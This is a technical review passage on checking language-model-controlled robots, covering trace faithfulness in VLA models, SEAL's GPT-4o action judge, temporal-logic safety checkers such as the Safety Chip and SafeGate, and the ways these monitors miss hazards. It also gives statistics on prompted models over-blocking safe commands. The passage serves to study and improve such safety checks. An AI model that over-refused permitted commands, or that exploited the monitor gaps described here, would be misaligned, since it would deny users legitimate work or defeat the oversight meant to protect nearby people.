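Differences in the instruction explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies, one of which shows the trace redirecting the robot while the other shows the robot doing just as well without it. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact. The model then gets the task from the instruction and the positions from the cameras, so deleting the trace removes little that it can't find elsewhere. Yin and colleagues found the same with their blank traces. In the comparison that gave Trinh and colleagues their 47.8 points, the instruction was wrong and the image fitted every task, so the model could identify the right objects only from the trace. A model can depend heavily on its trace in that situation and hardly at all in normal use.

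The effect of an edit also depends on the kind of claim edited. Trinh and colleagues changed the names of objects, while TRUST mostly corrected claims about whether the gripper was holding something. The model can check those claims itself, since one of its two cameras is on the wrist. Claims about which object was which were already 94% correct, so TRUST could correct little in the part of the trace that Trinh and colleagues found to be influential.

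There is one comparison that these differences don't cover. Both groups changed the objects in the trace while the instruction stayed correct, and only one of them found a loss. In an earlier round of tests on all four suites, Trinh and colleagues measured these costs:

| Suite | What the model needs language for | Cost of swapped names in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which of ten tasks to do in one scene | 19.3 points |
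| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 points |
| Long | Little, as the scene mostly settles the task | 4.7 points |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 points |

The average loss is about 8 points. Karnik and colleagues pooled the suites, so small losses elsewhere would partly mask a large loss on Goal, but an average loss of 8 points should still show up. They found a gain of 1 point, with an interval from a loss of 5 to a gain of 7. A loss of exactly 8 points would be outside that interval, roughly three standard errors from their result. But the 8-point figure has its own margin of error, and 100 attempts aren't many, so chance is still a possible explanation, though not a strong one.

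The edits may not have been equally severe. Trinh and colleagues renamed every object in every trace, while Karnik and colleagues left a chunk alone if its trace had no suitable claim to change. The choice of replacement could matter even more if the robot ignores mentions of objects that aren't on the table, as it did in the five recordings. LIBERO-Plus also makes the robot fail for reasons unrelated to the text, such as odd lighting, which leaves fewer successes that a bad trace could turn into failures. But the starting success rate was 86%, so this can explain only a small part of the difference.

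The results for meaningless text are even harder to reconcile. In tests by Yin and colleagues, random tokens lowered DeepThinkVLA's score by 11.7 points on average, and by 36.6 on Goal. Trinh and colleagues found random tokens less damaging than swapped names, which lowered scores by only 8 points on average. Karnik and colleagues found no measurable harm from gibberish. The two-channel idea explains the first result but not the last, since gibberish should have misled the model there too. The length of the random text might matter, or whether the model had been trained with reinforcement learning, which could have taught it to ignore nonsense.

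Most of this could be settled by running the same finished model on LIBERO-Goal with a correct instruction and comparing the model's own trace with an empty one, a random one, and one naming a different object that is actually on the table. The experiment would insert the model's own trace the same way as the others, to measure the effect of the format, and record which object the robot went for as well as whether it succeeded. If the robot often went for the object in the trace, the choice of tasks and replacement names would probably explain why the pooled results showed no loss. If it kept going for the object in the instruction, the 20.8-point loss would need another explanation, such as the way the group inserted its traces.

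## SEAL, a check that the actions will carry out the plan

TRUST made DeepThinkVLA's text more accurate, but the robot didn't succeed more often. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues, whose soup and butter task is the running example, reported that their model's written plans were correct 100% of the time on familiar tasks. Most failures on those tasks came from movements that didn't carry out the plan, such as grasping the cream cheese instead of the soup. Their method, SEAL (Steering for Embodied reasoning-action ALignment), leaves the text unchanged and looks for movements that match it.

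The 100% figure covers only ten tasks, with the same instructions as in training. The model had to recall one of ten short lists and track its position in that list, which is much easier than planning a new task.

### How SEAL picks a movement

The model is π0, trained further on LIBERO demonstrations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had divided into sub-tasks. SEAL itself needs no more training. It relies on the fact that the model's output is partly random, so the same image and plan can lead to different movements. Once the model has written "pick up the soup", SEAL goes through three steps:

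1. **Sample.** The model generates ten sequences of movements in parallel. Each one continues to the end of the sub-task.
2. **Predict.** Ten copies of the simulator carry out the sequences. They also supply the new images that the model needs along the way.
3. **Judge.** When a sequence ends, GPT-4o receives an image from the start of the task, the final images from the outside camera and the wrist camera, and the text of the sub-task. It answers whether the robot has achieved the sub-task. The robot uses the first sequence that passes.

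The judge needs no training either, but its prompt contains advice written for these tasks, such as checking whether the gripper holds a box or a can.

SEAL probably makes the whole system more faithful in the sense used in the Alpamayo section, although it doesn't make the policy itself more faithful. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the plan, GPT-4o would reject the sequences that end with the soup in the gripper, and the robot would pick up the butter as long as at least one of the ten sampled sequences did.

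### Results on familiar and new tasks

The comparison includes three other versions of π0. One writes no text. Another, V-GPS, also writes no text but samples ten action chunks and uses the one that a trained network scores highest. The third writes plans but has no check, so comparing it with SEAL shows what the check adds. Each version trained on three sets of demonstrations: the ten familiar tasks alone, those plus other tasks with the basket, and all of LIBERO's long and short tasks.

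The new tasks combine familiar skills. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model has learned to put the cream cheese and the butter in the basket, and to put the soup in by itself. It now has to put in the soup and the butter. A few of the published averages don't match the results for single tasks, so the figures here are averages of those results, with 50 attempts at each task.

| Tasks | Training set | No text | V-GPS | Plan, no check | SEAL |
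|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Ten tasks | 88% | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| Familiar | Plus basket tasks | 85% | 89% | 86% | 94% |
| Familiar | All tasks | 85% | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| New combinations (2) | Ten tasks | 14% | 17% | 18% | 16% |
| New combinations (9) | Plus basket tasks | 11% | 13% | 23% | 26% |
| New combinations (13) | All tasks | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

Wu and colleagues report a gain of 8% on familiar tasks, meaning percentage points. The results for single tasks show gains of 6 to 8 points, depending on the training set. For new combinations, they report a gain of "up to 15%" over the same model without the check. This is also in points, from 38% to 53%, a relative gain of nearly 40%. SEAL's gain over V-GPS was 37 points, but V-GPS had to score movements without information about their outcomes, while SEAL's judge was given the exact outcome of each one.

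With the two smaller training sets, the check made no clear difference on new combinations. The changes were −2 and +3 points, which could be chance. Each training set has its own list of new combinations, but the soup and butter task is on all three. With the smallest set, the planning model completed that task in 2% of attempts and SEAL in none. With the largest, the rates were 42% and 60%. The check can only choose among movements the policy produces, so it can help little until the policy sometimes gets the task right.

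Wu and colleagues also changed the ten familiar tasks in four ways, using the models trained on the largest set:

| Change | No text | V-GPS | Plan, no check | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 28% | 23% | 25% | 46% |

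The largest gain, 21 points, came with the new background and camera position, although SEAL still failed more than half the time. It also couldn't make up for a weak policy there. When putting a bowl in a drawer, the model without text succeeded in 72% of attempts, the planning model in 2% and SEAL in 32%.

### Ten samples and an unreliable judge

Suppose 40% of the movements the policy produces match the plan, and each sample is independent. The chance that all ten samples miss is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so at least one matches 99.4% of the time. The robot still has to identify a matching sample. If the judge accepts 90% of matching samples and 10% of the others, out of 100 samples it accepts 36 that match and 6 that don't. About 86% of accepted samples therefore match the plan.

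For a share p of matching samples, a judge that accepts a share t of the matches and f of the mismatches gives

Pr(right | accepted) = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

| Samples that match the plan | At least one match in ten | Accepted sample is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | almost 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 86% |
| 10% | 65% | 50% |
| 2% | 18% | 16% |

The number of samples isn't in the formula, so sampling more than ten times would hardly help a policy that matches its plan 40% of the time. A stricter judge would help more, because if it accepted only 2% of the mismatches, an accepted sample would be right 97% of the time. The difference compounds over a whole task. Four sub-tasks at 86% each all succeed only 54% of the time, though without any check they would all succeed less than 3% of the time (0.4⁴).

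In the tests, going from one sample to ten raised success on new combinations by 15 points, and each additional sample helped less than the one before. The improvement was also smaller than the arithmetic predicts. The planning model completed the soup and butter task in 42% of attempts, and SEAL completed it in 60%. The judge in the example would bring the total to about 90% if the planning model's failures were spread evenly over the four sub-tasks, or to about 87% if they all came from one sub-task.

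Part of the shortfall may come from the judge. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o has trouble telling whether the gripper is touching an object, and makes more mistakes when something blocks the view. The samples probably aren't independent, because a policy tends to repeat its mistakes, as with the retries in the first section. Some plans for new tasks may also have been wrong, and the check can't correct those.

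### From the simulator to a real table

All of these tests took place in a simulator, and SEAL used the same simulator to predict outcomes, so every prediction was exact. When a sequence passes, the software sets all ten copies to that sequence's final state, and the task continues from there. In effect, the robot gets up to ten attempts at each sub-task, and the failed ones don't change the scene. On a real table, SEAL would need a simulated copy of the scene or a world model, a network that predicts the effects of the robot's movements. If the prediction is wrong, the judge may approve a movement that knocks the soup over.

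The check also adds computing time, which averages 347 milliseconds per step with ten samples and 147 with one. But this average spreads the judge's work over many steps, and a single answer from GPT-4o takes 7 to 10 seconds. A real arm would have to wait that long before each sub-task. Its movements would also be chosen for a predicted scene, so it couldn't react if the tin had rolled away in the meantime. *CheckVLA* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing a world model's prediction with what happens while the robot carries out a chunk. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned predictor to decide how much of a chunk to carry out before the policy looks again.

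SEAL also makes the robot carry out a wrong plan more reliably. The judge receives the sub-task but not the user's instruction. If the model has written "pick up the cream cheese" when the user wanted butter, the judge will reject a sequence that happens to grasp the butter. The judge also doesn't check whether the plan is permitted, which the next section covers. It sees only images from the start and end of the movement, so it could pass one that swings the soup over somebody's laptop on the way.

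### Learned predictions on real robot arms

Forewarn, a forerunner of SEAL, had already used a world model on a real robot arm (*From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025). It samples several movements, predicts their outcomes with the world model, and has a VLM describe and compare those outcomes. The VLM did much better with the world model's predictions than when it had to predict the outcomes itself.

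*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested Forewarn again alongside an extended version that can ask the user a question. For each task, the world model learned from recordings of 100 demonstrations and 250 of the policy's own attempts. One Gemini model describes the ten predicted outcomes in words, and another chooses among the descriptions or rejects them all. The policy writes no plan, so the check compares the outcomes with the user's instruction.

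| Real arm, 20 attempts per figure | Policy alone | Forewarn | With questions to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin, clear instruction | 35% | 80% | 85% |
| Cup into a bin, ambiguous instruction | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Block into a hole, clear instruction | 30% | 65% | 70% |
| Block into a hole, ambiguous instruction | 30% | 40% | 55% |

With a clear instruction, checking the predicted outcomes raised success by 45 and 35 points, so the check can work on a real arm even with imperfect predictions. But the policy had learned only two ways to do each task, such as placing the cup in the left or right bin, so picking the right sample was fairly easy. With ambiguous instructions, the VLM was overconfident and often settled on one reading. It could also choose a bad movement when all ten were bad. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower success with the block partly to the world model,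 which doesn't predict precise contact well.

Another system, *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026), checks a plan before the robot starts. GPT-4o proposes three plans for moving coloured blocks, a world model predicts the scene after each step, and a trained critic estimates whether the result meets the goal. Over 60 attempts on a cheap real arm, the success rate was 83.3%, compared with 53.3% when the robot carried out GPT-4o's first plan. Each round of planning took 24 seconds instead of 3.4.

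Better plans explain little of that 30-point gain. GPT-4o's first plan was correct in 93.3% of attempts, and the check raised this to 100%. The other 27 points came from fewer failed movements, although both versions used the same skills. Some of the chosen plans may have been easier to carry out, but the world model can't have predicted the failed movements, because it learned from simulated scenes in which a block appears near its target with no arm present. Bad grasps and placements caused all of Verify2Act's remaining failures, and these are the failures SEAL is meant to catch.

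When Eze and Crick used an older world model that predicted poorly, the critic couldn't approve 38% of the plans, and the robot carried them out anyway. The unapproved plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the approved ones, so the critic's approval didn't indicate that a plan was more likely to succeed.

### Moving the check into training

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, check actions during training instead of at run time. Their model, CoRAct, writes how the gripper should move and where it should end up in the image. During training, it generates eight action chunks for the same text and predicts an image of each outcome. The reward is higher the more closely a chunk matches the stated movement and its predicted image matches the stated position. At run time, the model needs to sample only one chunk.

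After this training, the gripper did what the text specified in 92% of cases, up from 70%. Success rose by only 4 points on VLABench and 2 on another set of simulated tasks, and with about 500 attempts per figure, both gains could be due to chance. The benefit was clearer when GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the text during the task. In a flower-arranging task, the corrections raised success from 24% to 52% without the training and from 26% to 66% with it. There were only 50 attempts per figure, but the result fits the idea that correcting a robot's text helps more if the robot acts on it.

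On a real robot, CoRAct succeeded in 47% to 63% of attempts at three tasks, compared with 27% to 57% for π0.5. The comparison doesn't include CoRAct without the extra training, so it doesn't show how much the check contributed. The method also covers only text about the next movement. For a sub-task such as "pick up the soup", the reward would have to depend on whether the predicted image shows the soup in the gripper. In SEAL, GPT-4o makes that judgement and sometimes gets it wrong.

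## The Safety Chip and SafeGate, checks of a plan against safety rules

A robot can carry out its plan perfectly and still do something the people in the house wouldn't allow, which SEAL doesn't test for. A separate program can check the plan against the house rules before the robot starts, if someone has written the rules in a form the program can evaluate. The Safety Chip and several later systems use temporal logic for this, a notation for statements about what is true at different times.

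### One rule, checked by hand

Take the rule "never carry the kettle past a person while it is hot". It depends on three facts, each of which is true or false at any moment: the robot is holding the kettle (hold), the kettle is hot (hot), and a person is within one metre of the robot (near). Linear temporal logic combines such facts with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and a few operators about time:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
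|---|---|---|
| G x (always) | x is true now and at every later moment | G ¬broken: the cup never breaks |
| F x (eventually) | x is true now or at some later moment | F filled: the cup gets filled at some point |
| x U y (until) | y becomes true at some point, and x is true at every moment before that | ¬hold U boiled: the robot leaves the kettle alone until it has boiled |

The kettle rule then becomes

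G ¬(hold ∧ hot ∧ near)

In words, there is never a moment when all three facts are true. Suppose a user wants hot water in a cup. The kettle is on the counter, the cup is on the table, and somebody is washing up at the sink between them. A robot might write this plan:

| Step | hold | hot | near | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Switch on the kettle and let it boil | no | yes | no | holds |
| 2. Pick up the kettle | yes | yes | no | holds |
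| 3. Carry the kettle as far as the sink | yes | yes | yes | **fails** |
| 4. Carry the kettle on to the table | yes | yes | no | holds |
| 5. Pour the water into the cup | yes | yes | no | holds |
| 6. Put the kettle down | no | yes | no | holds |

Because the rule has to hold at every moment, step 3 is enough to reject the plan. One repair is to bring the cup to the kettle:

| Step | hold | hot | near | Rule |
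|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Go past the sink and pick up the cup | no | no | yes | holds |
| 2. Carry the cup past the sink to the counter | no | no | yes | holds |
| 3. Switch on the kettle and let it boil | no | yes | no | holds |
| 4. Pick up the kettle | yes | yes | no | holds |
| 5. Pour the water into the cup | yes | yes | no | holds |
| 6. Put the kettle back | no | yes | no | holds |

The robot still passes the person twice, but with a cold, empty cup. If the user then wants the water at the table, the robot can carry a full cup of boiling water past the same person without breaking the rule, which covers only the kettle. A plan with too little detail can also hide a violation. If the first plan had combined steps 3 and 4 into "carry the kettle to the table", a checker that looked only at the situation after each step would have passed the plan, because the robot ends up safely at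 the table.

### The Safety Chip, which blocks actions one at a time

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a checker of this kind at Brown University. It works with a planner that chooses one action at a time from a list, in the style of SayCan:

1. A person writes the rules in English.
2. GPT-4 picks out the objects and places in each rule, software matches them to names the robot knows, and GPT-4 translates the sentence into a formula.
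3. An expert in temporal logic checks the formulas. Experts find this easier than writing formulas from scratch.
4. Software joins the formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton, a diagram of the situations that matter to the rules and the possible changes between them.
5. Whenever the planner proposes an action, the software follows the resulting change through the automaton. If the change leads to a situation from which the robot can no longer satisfy the rules, the software removes the action.
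6. A language model receives the rules, the blocked action and the facts it would have changed, and writes an explanation. The software adds the explanation to the planner's prompt, and the planner tries again.

Without the explanation, a planner whose chosen action is blocked would probably propose a similar one next. The automaton also covers rules about what the robot must do later. For example, if the robot must close the fridge after opening it, it may open the fridge but can't declare the task finished while the door is open.

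Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome, with one to five rules at a time. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot visited rooms, and the other also covered objects. In this table, "obeyed" is the share of runs in which the robot broke no rule.

| | Room rules: success | Room rules: obeyed | Object rules: success | Object rules: obeyed |
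|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the planner's prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Same, with experts' wording | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% figures are nearly guaranteed by the design, since the automaton that blocks actions also defines what counts as a violation. The planner still completed 98% of the tasks, which is more informative. Yang and colleagues don't count false rejections separately, but a wrong formula can block an action that the task needs, so the lower success with unchecked formulas gives an idea of how much false rejections reduce task completion.

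With the Safety Chip, a Spot robot obeyed every rule in all runs and succeeded in 98% of them, across two tasks with up to ten rules each. When the rules were put in the planner's prompt instead, the robot also succeeded in 98% of runs, but it obeyed all the rules in only 34%, and never when there were more than five. A planner that wrote its whole plan as a program succeeded in 53% of runs and obeyed the rules in 55%. In three further tests, where the rules contradicted the task, the Safety Chip stopped the robot, while the other two planners broke the rules.

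The planner was GPT-4 from June 2023. Newer models would probably obey more rules from a prompt alone, but the leading models' answers to ASIMOV-2.0's picture questions in 2025 showed that they don't obey all of them. Many of the test rules have little to do with danger. To deliver a book, for instance, the Spot robot had to turn on the coffee machine before picking the book up. Rules like this measure obedience well, but the tests don't show whether anyone could write a list of rules that covers the real hazards in a home.

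### SafeGate, which can refuse the command itself

The Safety Chip does not block a dangerous command that breaks none of its rules. SafeGate, presented in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by checking the command before a planner writes any plan or code. A language model checks the command itself, the surroundings and what is known about the user, each for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational (the robot can't do the task safely) and consequential (the result is dangerous, such as a box left on the stairs).

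With "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the model should list burns as a hazard and the daughter's age as a missing fact. It then matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, and fixed rules make the decision:

- SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented, as with throwing a knife at somebody.
- It defers if an important fact is missing, if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, or if no template covers the hazard. In the last case a person has to add a template.
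- Otherwise it authorises the command.

An authorised command comes with a "contract" assembled from the templates. Guards are conditions that must be true before a particular action, such as a closed lid before the robot lifts the kettle. Invariants, like the kettle rule, must be true in every state. Abort conditions describe dangers that must never occur. SafeGate works through the plan step by step, recording where things are, what is hot or sharp and how close people are, and uses the Z3 solver to test the conditions. If repeated repairs fail, it rejects the command after all. During the task, a monitor tests the same conditions before and after each action and halts the robot at the first violation. The contracts have no separate conditions for what must be true when a skill ends, such as "the kettle is back on its base". *SafePlan* (2025), an earlier framework, included such postconditions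 but used a language model to reason about them.

Obi and colleagues tested the decision on 230 commands, including 83 safe and 100 unsafe ones. They compared SafeGate with two language models given a safety prompt and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which check commands against logical rules and can't ask questions. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

| | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands blocked | Ambiguous commands deferred |
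|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 7% | 28% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0% | 48% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0% | 88% | 72% |
| SELP | 26% | 14% | – |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 25% | – |

SafeGate improves on the prompted models by blocking far fewer safe commands. It also blocked fewer safe commands than SELP, 6 compared with 12, but that difference could be chance. The comparison with SELP also somewhat favours SafeGate, because SELP was designed to check plans assuming that the command is safe. Even with no failures in 100 unsafe commands, the true failure rate could be around 3%.

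A robot should ask when a command is ambiguous, because it may otherwise guess wrong about, for example, what is in an unlabelled bottle. The last column shows that SafeGate deferred in this way only about a quarter of the time. Obi and colleagues describe this as selective, since structured reasoning can settle some of the cases, but they also write that the deferrals need more work.

In 30 simulated scenarios, each with a hidden hazard, SafeGate blocked every command and RoboGuard let through 28. A program that refused everything would also have scored perfectly, because none of the scenarios was safe. SafeGate therefore never checked a plan in this test, and there is no task success rate. The test with 230 commands also covered only the decision to allow or block a command. The evidence for the solver and the monitor comes from trials on a real robot, which Obi and colleagues describe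 without giving numbers.

### VerifyLLM, where a language model does the checking

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses temporal logic more loosely. A language model translates the task into a formula, and software checks only that the formula is well formed. A language model then goes through the plan with a sliding window of about five actions and the facts named in the formula. It can keep, move or delete an action, or insert a missing one before it. In a plan for making tea, it should notice that the robot never adds tea and pours twice.

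The formula for a simple version of that task is F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve). It requires all three steps, in any order, so a robot that served before heating the water would satisfy it. The method relies on the language model's common sense to catch a wrong order.

The test used 71 household instructions with reference plans. A small model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, wrote the original plans, and Claude corrected them. The figures are average errors per plan.

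| | Missing steps | Extra steps | Order errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Corrected, without the formula | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |
| Corrected, with the formula | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |

Claude removed about 40% of the order errors and almost none of the missing steps. The formula made hardly any difference. The measure of order is also crude because it compares the plans position by position. One missing step at the start makes all the later steps count as errors, and a different order that would work equally well is also counted as wrong. Grigorev and colleagues call the process verification, but it is a review by a language model and doesn't guarantee that the plan is correct. Such a review may be useful where nobody has written any rules.

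### EvoPlan, with limits on distance, speed and time

A fact like "near" is either true or false, but a moving robot needs limits in metres and seconds. Signal temporal logic adds these. In place of a yes or no, it can give a robustness score, which measures how far a movement stays within a limit. For the rule "always keep 0.5 metres from people", with d(t) as the distance to the nearest person at time t, the score is

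ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 0.5)

A path that comes within 0.8 metres of a person scores 0.3, and one that comes within 0.4 metres scores −0.1, which is a violation. The score lets a program choose the safest of several movements even if none of them is comfortable.

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) learns such limits from recordings of people steering robots along pavements. It alters the recordings to make bad examples, such as driving faster or crowding pedestrians, and searches for a formula that separates these from the originals. This produced 17 limits that must always hold, including a maximum speed of 2.6 metres a second and a minimum clearance of 0.48 metres. EvoPlan can block a policy's next move if a short prediction shows it breaking a limit, or it can check the route for each step of a written plan and ask for a new plan if the route fails. A language model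 writes the plan and repairs it until a standard plan checker accepts it. Writing and repairing plans this way solved 98.5% of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator.

In 1,839 simulated runs among people, the blocking cut the share that ended in a collision from 38% to 19% for one navigation policy and from 30% to 5% for another. The success rate hardly changed (59% to 58%, and 32% to 33%), so most of the runs that no longer ended in a collision must have failed in some other way. Limits learned from driving data cut a driving model's collisions from 14 to 4.

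However, the learned limits are a poor definition of danger. The formula flagged only 52% of recorded contacts with people in the same simulator and raised a false alarm in 22% of the stretches without contact. The clearance of 0.48 metres reflects how close the operators happened to drive, and nobody has shown that it is safe for a robot carrying a kettle.

In a simulated factory with 9 to 15 people walking about, a robot completed the routes of all five missions, with one collision. The collision happened in the densest part of the crowd, where EvoPlan couldn't find an acceptable new plan in time. A check that rejects every bad route doesn't guarantee that a good one exists, and people can still walk into a robot that is waiting.

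### What a proof covers

A successful check by the Safety Chip or SafeGate's solver proves that the plan, as written, satisfies the formulas. The robot will obey the rule in practice only if the formula also expresses what the person meant, the facts about the scene are true, and the robot moves as the plan describes. Yang and colleagues state that the simulator supplied the facts in VirtualHome, and that on the Spot robot they assumed the checked formulas were correct and there would be no mechanical failures.

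In the prompt that teaches GPT-4 to translate rules, one formula reverses its rule. The rule is that the robot can't go to B if it hasn't picked up A, but the formula forbids picking up A before the robot is at B. If A is a tray and B is the table, the checker would block a robot that correctly fetched the tray first and approve one that went to the table without it. The approval would be a valid proof, but of compliance with the wrong rule. An expert would probably notice a single reversed formula, but many households don't have an expert. Li and Zhao (2025), in *T³ Planner*, reran an earlier system that translated instructions into signal temporal logic and found that most of its failures came from the translation.

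Reading the formulas gives less protection when the camera misses a person. If it doesn't detect the person at the sink, "near" stays false and the first kettle plan passes at every step. ER 2, Google DeepMind's planner, scored 93% at noticing people within one metre. If that meant 7 missed people in every 100, the checker would approve about 7 of every 100 plans that it should reject for this reason, however carefully someone had written the rule. Facts about objects are no easier to detect. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 detectors built on VLMs that judged whether a robot had handled an object successfully. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. A checker that relied on it might often record the kettle as back on its base when it was still in the gripper.

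The person may also arrive after the check. *LEASH* addresses this with a "commit gate". During a long skill, the gate reviews a step that can't be undone, such as letting go of an object, just before the robot performs it. The review is up to date, but it relies on a model's safety score, which doesn't prove that the step is safe.

Finally, the robot may not follow the plan. In the repaired kettle plan, step 5 is to pour the water into the cup at the counter. A policy that has drifted a few centimetres, like those SEAL tries to catch, might pour it over the counter's edge. The checker has no description of the movement within a step, so its proof would still be correct even if the water scalded somebody. EvoPlan goes further than the others here because it checks the planned route and then monitors the robot's measured route, but it covers driving, not the path of a gripper.

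### Why named skills are easier to check than free text

All these proofs depend on knowing what each step does. A skill called "pick up the kettle" can have preconditions and effects, like an action in STRIPS, and the checker uses these to fill in the columns of the table. A reasoning trace doesn't list preconditions or effects. In the trace from Zawalski and colleagues, the cup is below the arm and the arm should move down. To test the kettle rule, a program would have to work out from this whether the arm will end up near a person. A language model could translate the sentence into facts, but it could also mistranslate it. It also can't recover anything the trace leaves out, and even an entirely accurate trace may leave out the person at the sink.

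Traces also tend to describe only the next movement, so the checker can block a step that immediately breaks a rule, but it can't detect that picking up the kettle now will leave the robot with no permitted way to the table.

If a planner has to call skills by name, software can also enforce a rule by refusing to run a skill, which leaves the arm where it is. DeepThinkVLA succeeded about as often without its text, so rejecting or correcting the trace of a VLA like it may have no effect on the arm. The only reliable way to enforce the rule on such a VLA is to block the movement itself.

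Quartey proposes a compromise, a system called PACTS. Each of its learned skills produces both a movement and a prediction of which facts the movement will make true. A planner can use these predictions to combine skills and to detect when one hasn't worked. The predictions come from a neural network and can be wrong, but a program can check them against a rule without interpreting a sentence.

### Speed limits and protective stops

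A plan check also takes time. When a person came too close to Nukapotula and colleagues' robot in a real office, getting a new plan took a median of 18 seconds, long enough for somebody walking at 1.4 metres a second to cover 25 metres. A simpler layer, which only sent the robot a new driving command, reacted in a median of 220 milliseconds. It reacted 28 times in six runs, and the closest approach was 0.975 metres, slightly inside the one-metre limit. A plain distance measurement triggered these reactions, not the learned formula.

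How much room a robot needs depends on its speed. Suppose it drives at speed v towards a person who is walking towards it at speed w. It reacts after a time t and then brakes at a rate b. By the time it has stopped, the gap has shrunk by

v × t + v² / (2b) + w × (t + v / b)

The first two terms are the distance the robot moves, and the last is the distance the person moves. With a reaction time of 0.22 seconds, a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second and an assumed braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, a robot driving at 1 metre per second needs a gap of about 1.5 metres to stop in time. At 0.25 metres per second, it needs about 0.55 metres. A robot that reacts only when somebody is within one metre can therefore stop in time only at the lower of these speeds.

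This is the reason for a speed limit, and for a protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor detects somebody too close or an unexpected force. Neither depends on the plan, the formulas or a correct reading of the whole scene, so both still work when the planner has missed something. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes more refined versions. Some systems calculate every position the robot could reach and reject an action if any position is unsafe. Others use a control barrier function, which changes a motor command as little as possible to keep the robot within safe limits. These methods also rely on assumptions, for example about how well the robot brakes, but those assumptions are easier to test than the assumption that a language model has understood the scene.

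Low-level protection can't replace the rules either, because a distance sensor doesn't detect that the kettle is hot. Stopping isn't always safe. SafeGate's monitor halts the robot at any violation and then refuses all further actions, which could leave it standing beside the person at the sink with a full kettle in its gripper. Someone has to decide in advance what the robot should do then, such as backing away slowly or setting the kettle down.

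## KnowNo, a robot that asks for help when its plan is uncertain

SafeGate can refuse a command or defer it to a person before the robot moves. Without a layer like this, the robot's policy receives every instruction directly, including ones that make no sense. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the robot never stayed still when given such an instruction.

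### Instructions that the robot can't carry out

Jang and colleagues used LIBERO-Goal, where one simulated kitchen scene allows ten tasks. They ran each policy from the same 200 starting positions with the same random numbers and changed only the instruction, so any difference in behaviour came from the instruction. After every step, software checked whether the robot had completed any of the tasks. The robot counted as holding still only if it completed no task, touched nothing and moved its hand less than 5 cm.

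The impossible instructions named objects in the scene but asked for things the robot can't do, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red". The group gave them to two versions of GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. One was Nvidia's own version for LIBERO-Goal, and the group trained the other. The table shows how often the robot completed some task in the scene.

| Instruction | Nvidia's version | The group's version |
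|---|---|---|
| The task that belongs to the starting position | 96.5% | 94.0% |
| A different task in the scene | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| None | 43.5% | 63.0% |
| "xxx" | 49.5% | 63.0% |
| A task with an object that isn't there | – | 63.5% |
| An impossible action | 73.0% | 61.0% |

Both versions moved in every one of these attempts, including the 400 with impossible instructions. When the instruction named a different task in the scene, the robot nearly always did that task, so the instruction determines which task the robot carries out but not whether it starts. Four other policies also moved in every attempt without an instruction, and one of them, π0.5, completed a task in 94% of attempts.

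The usual success rate does not show this behaviour. Without an instruction, the group's version completed the task paired with the starting position in only 6.5% of attempts, so the robot appears to have done very little.

The training data probably explains the result. Every example pairs an instruction with a movement, and some datasets leave out the moments when the robot stands still, so the policy never gets an example in which the right response is to wait.

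Jang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. It never stopped the robot, and with three of the six policies it led to more unrequested tasks.
- They compared the first action chunk for the given instruction with the chunk for an empty one, and held the arm still if the two were nearly the same. This worked for five policies when the input was empty, vague or meaningless. With π0.5, it also blocked 22% of proper instructions.
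- They trained GR00T to stay still when the input wasn't a task. The robot then completed nothing on such inputs, though its arm often drifted. When the instruction named an absent object, it still completed some task in 66% to 70% of attempts.

The chunk comparison wasn't tested on impossible instructions. It would probably accept many of them, because a sentence about cream cheese can change the robot's first movement even if the robot can't do what the sentence describes.

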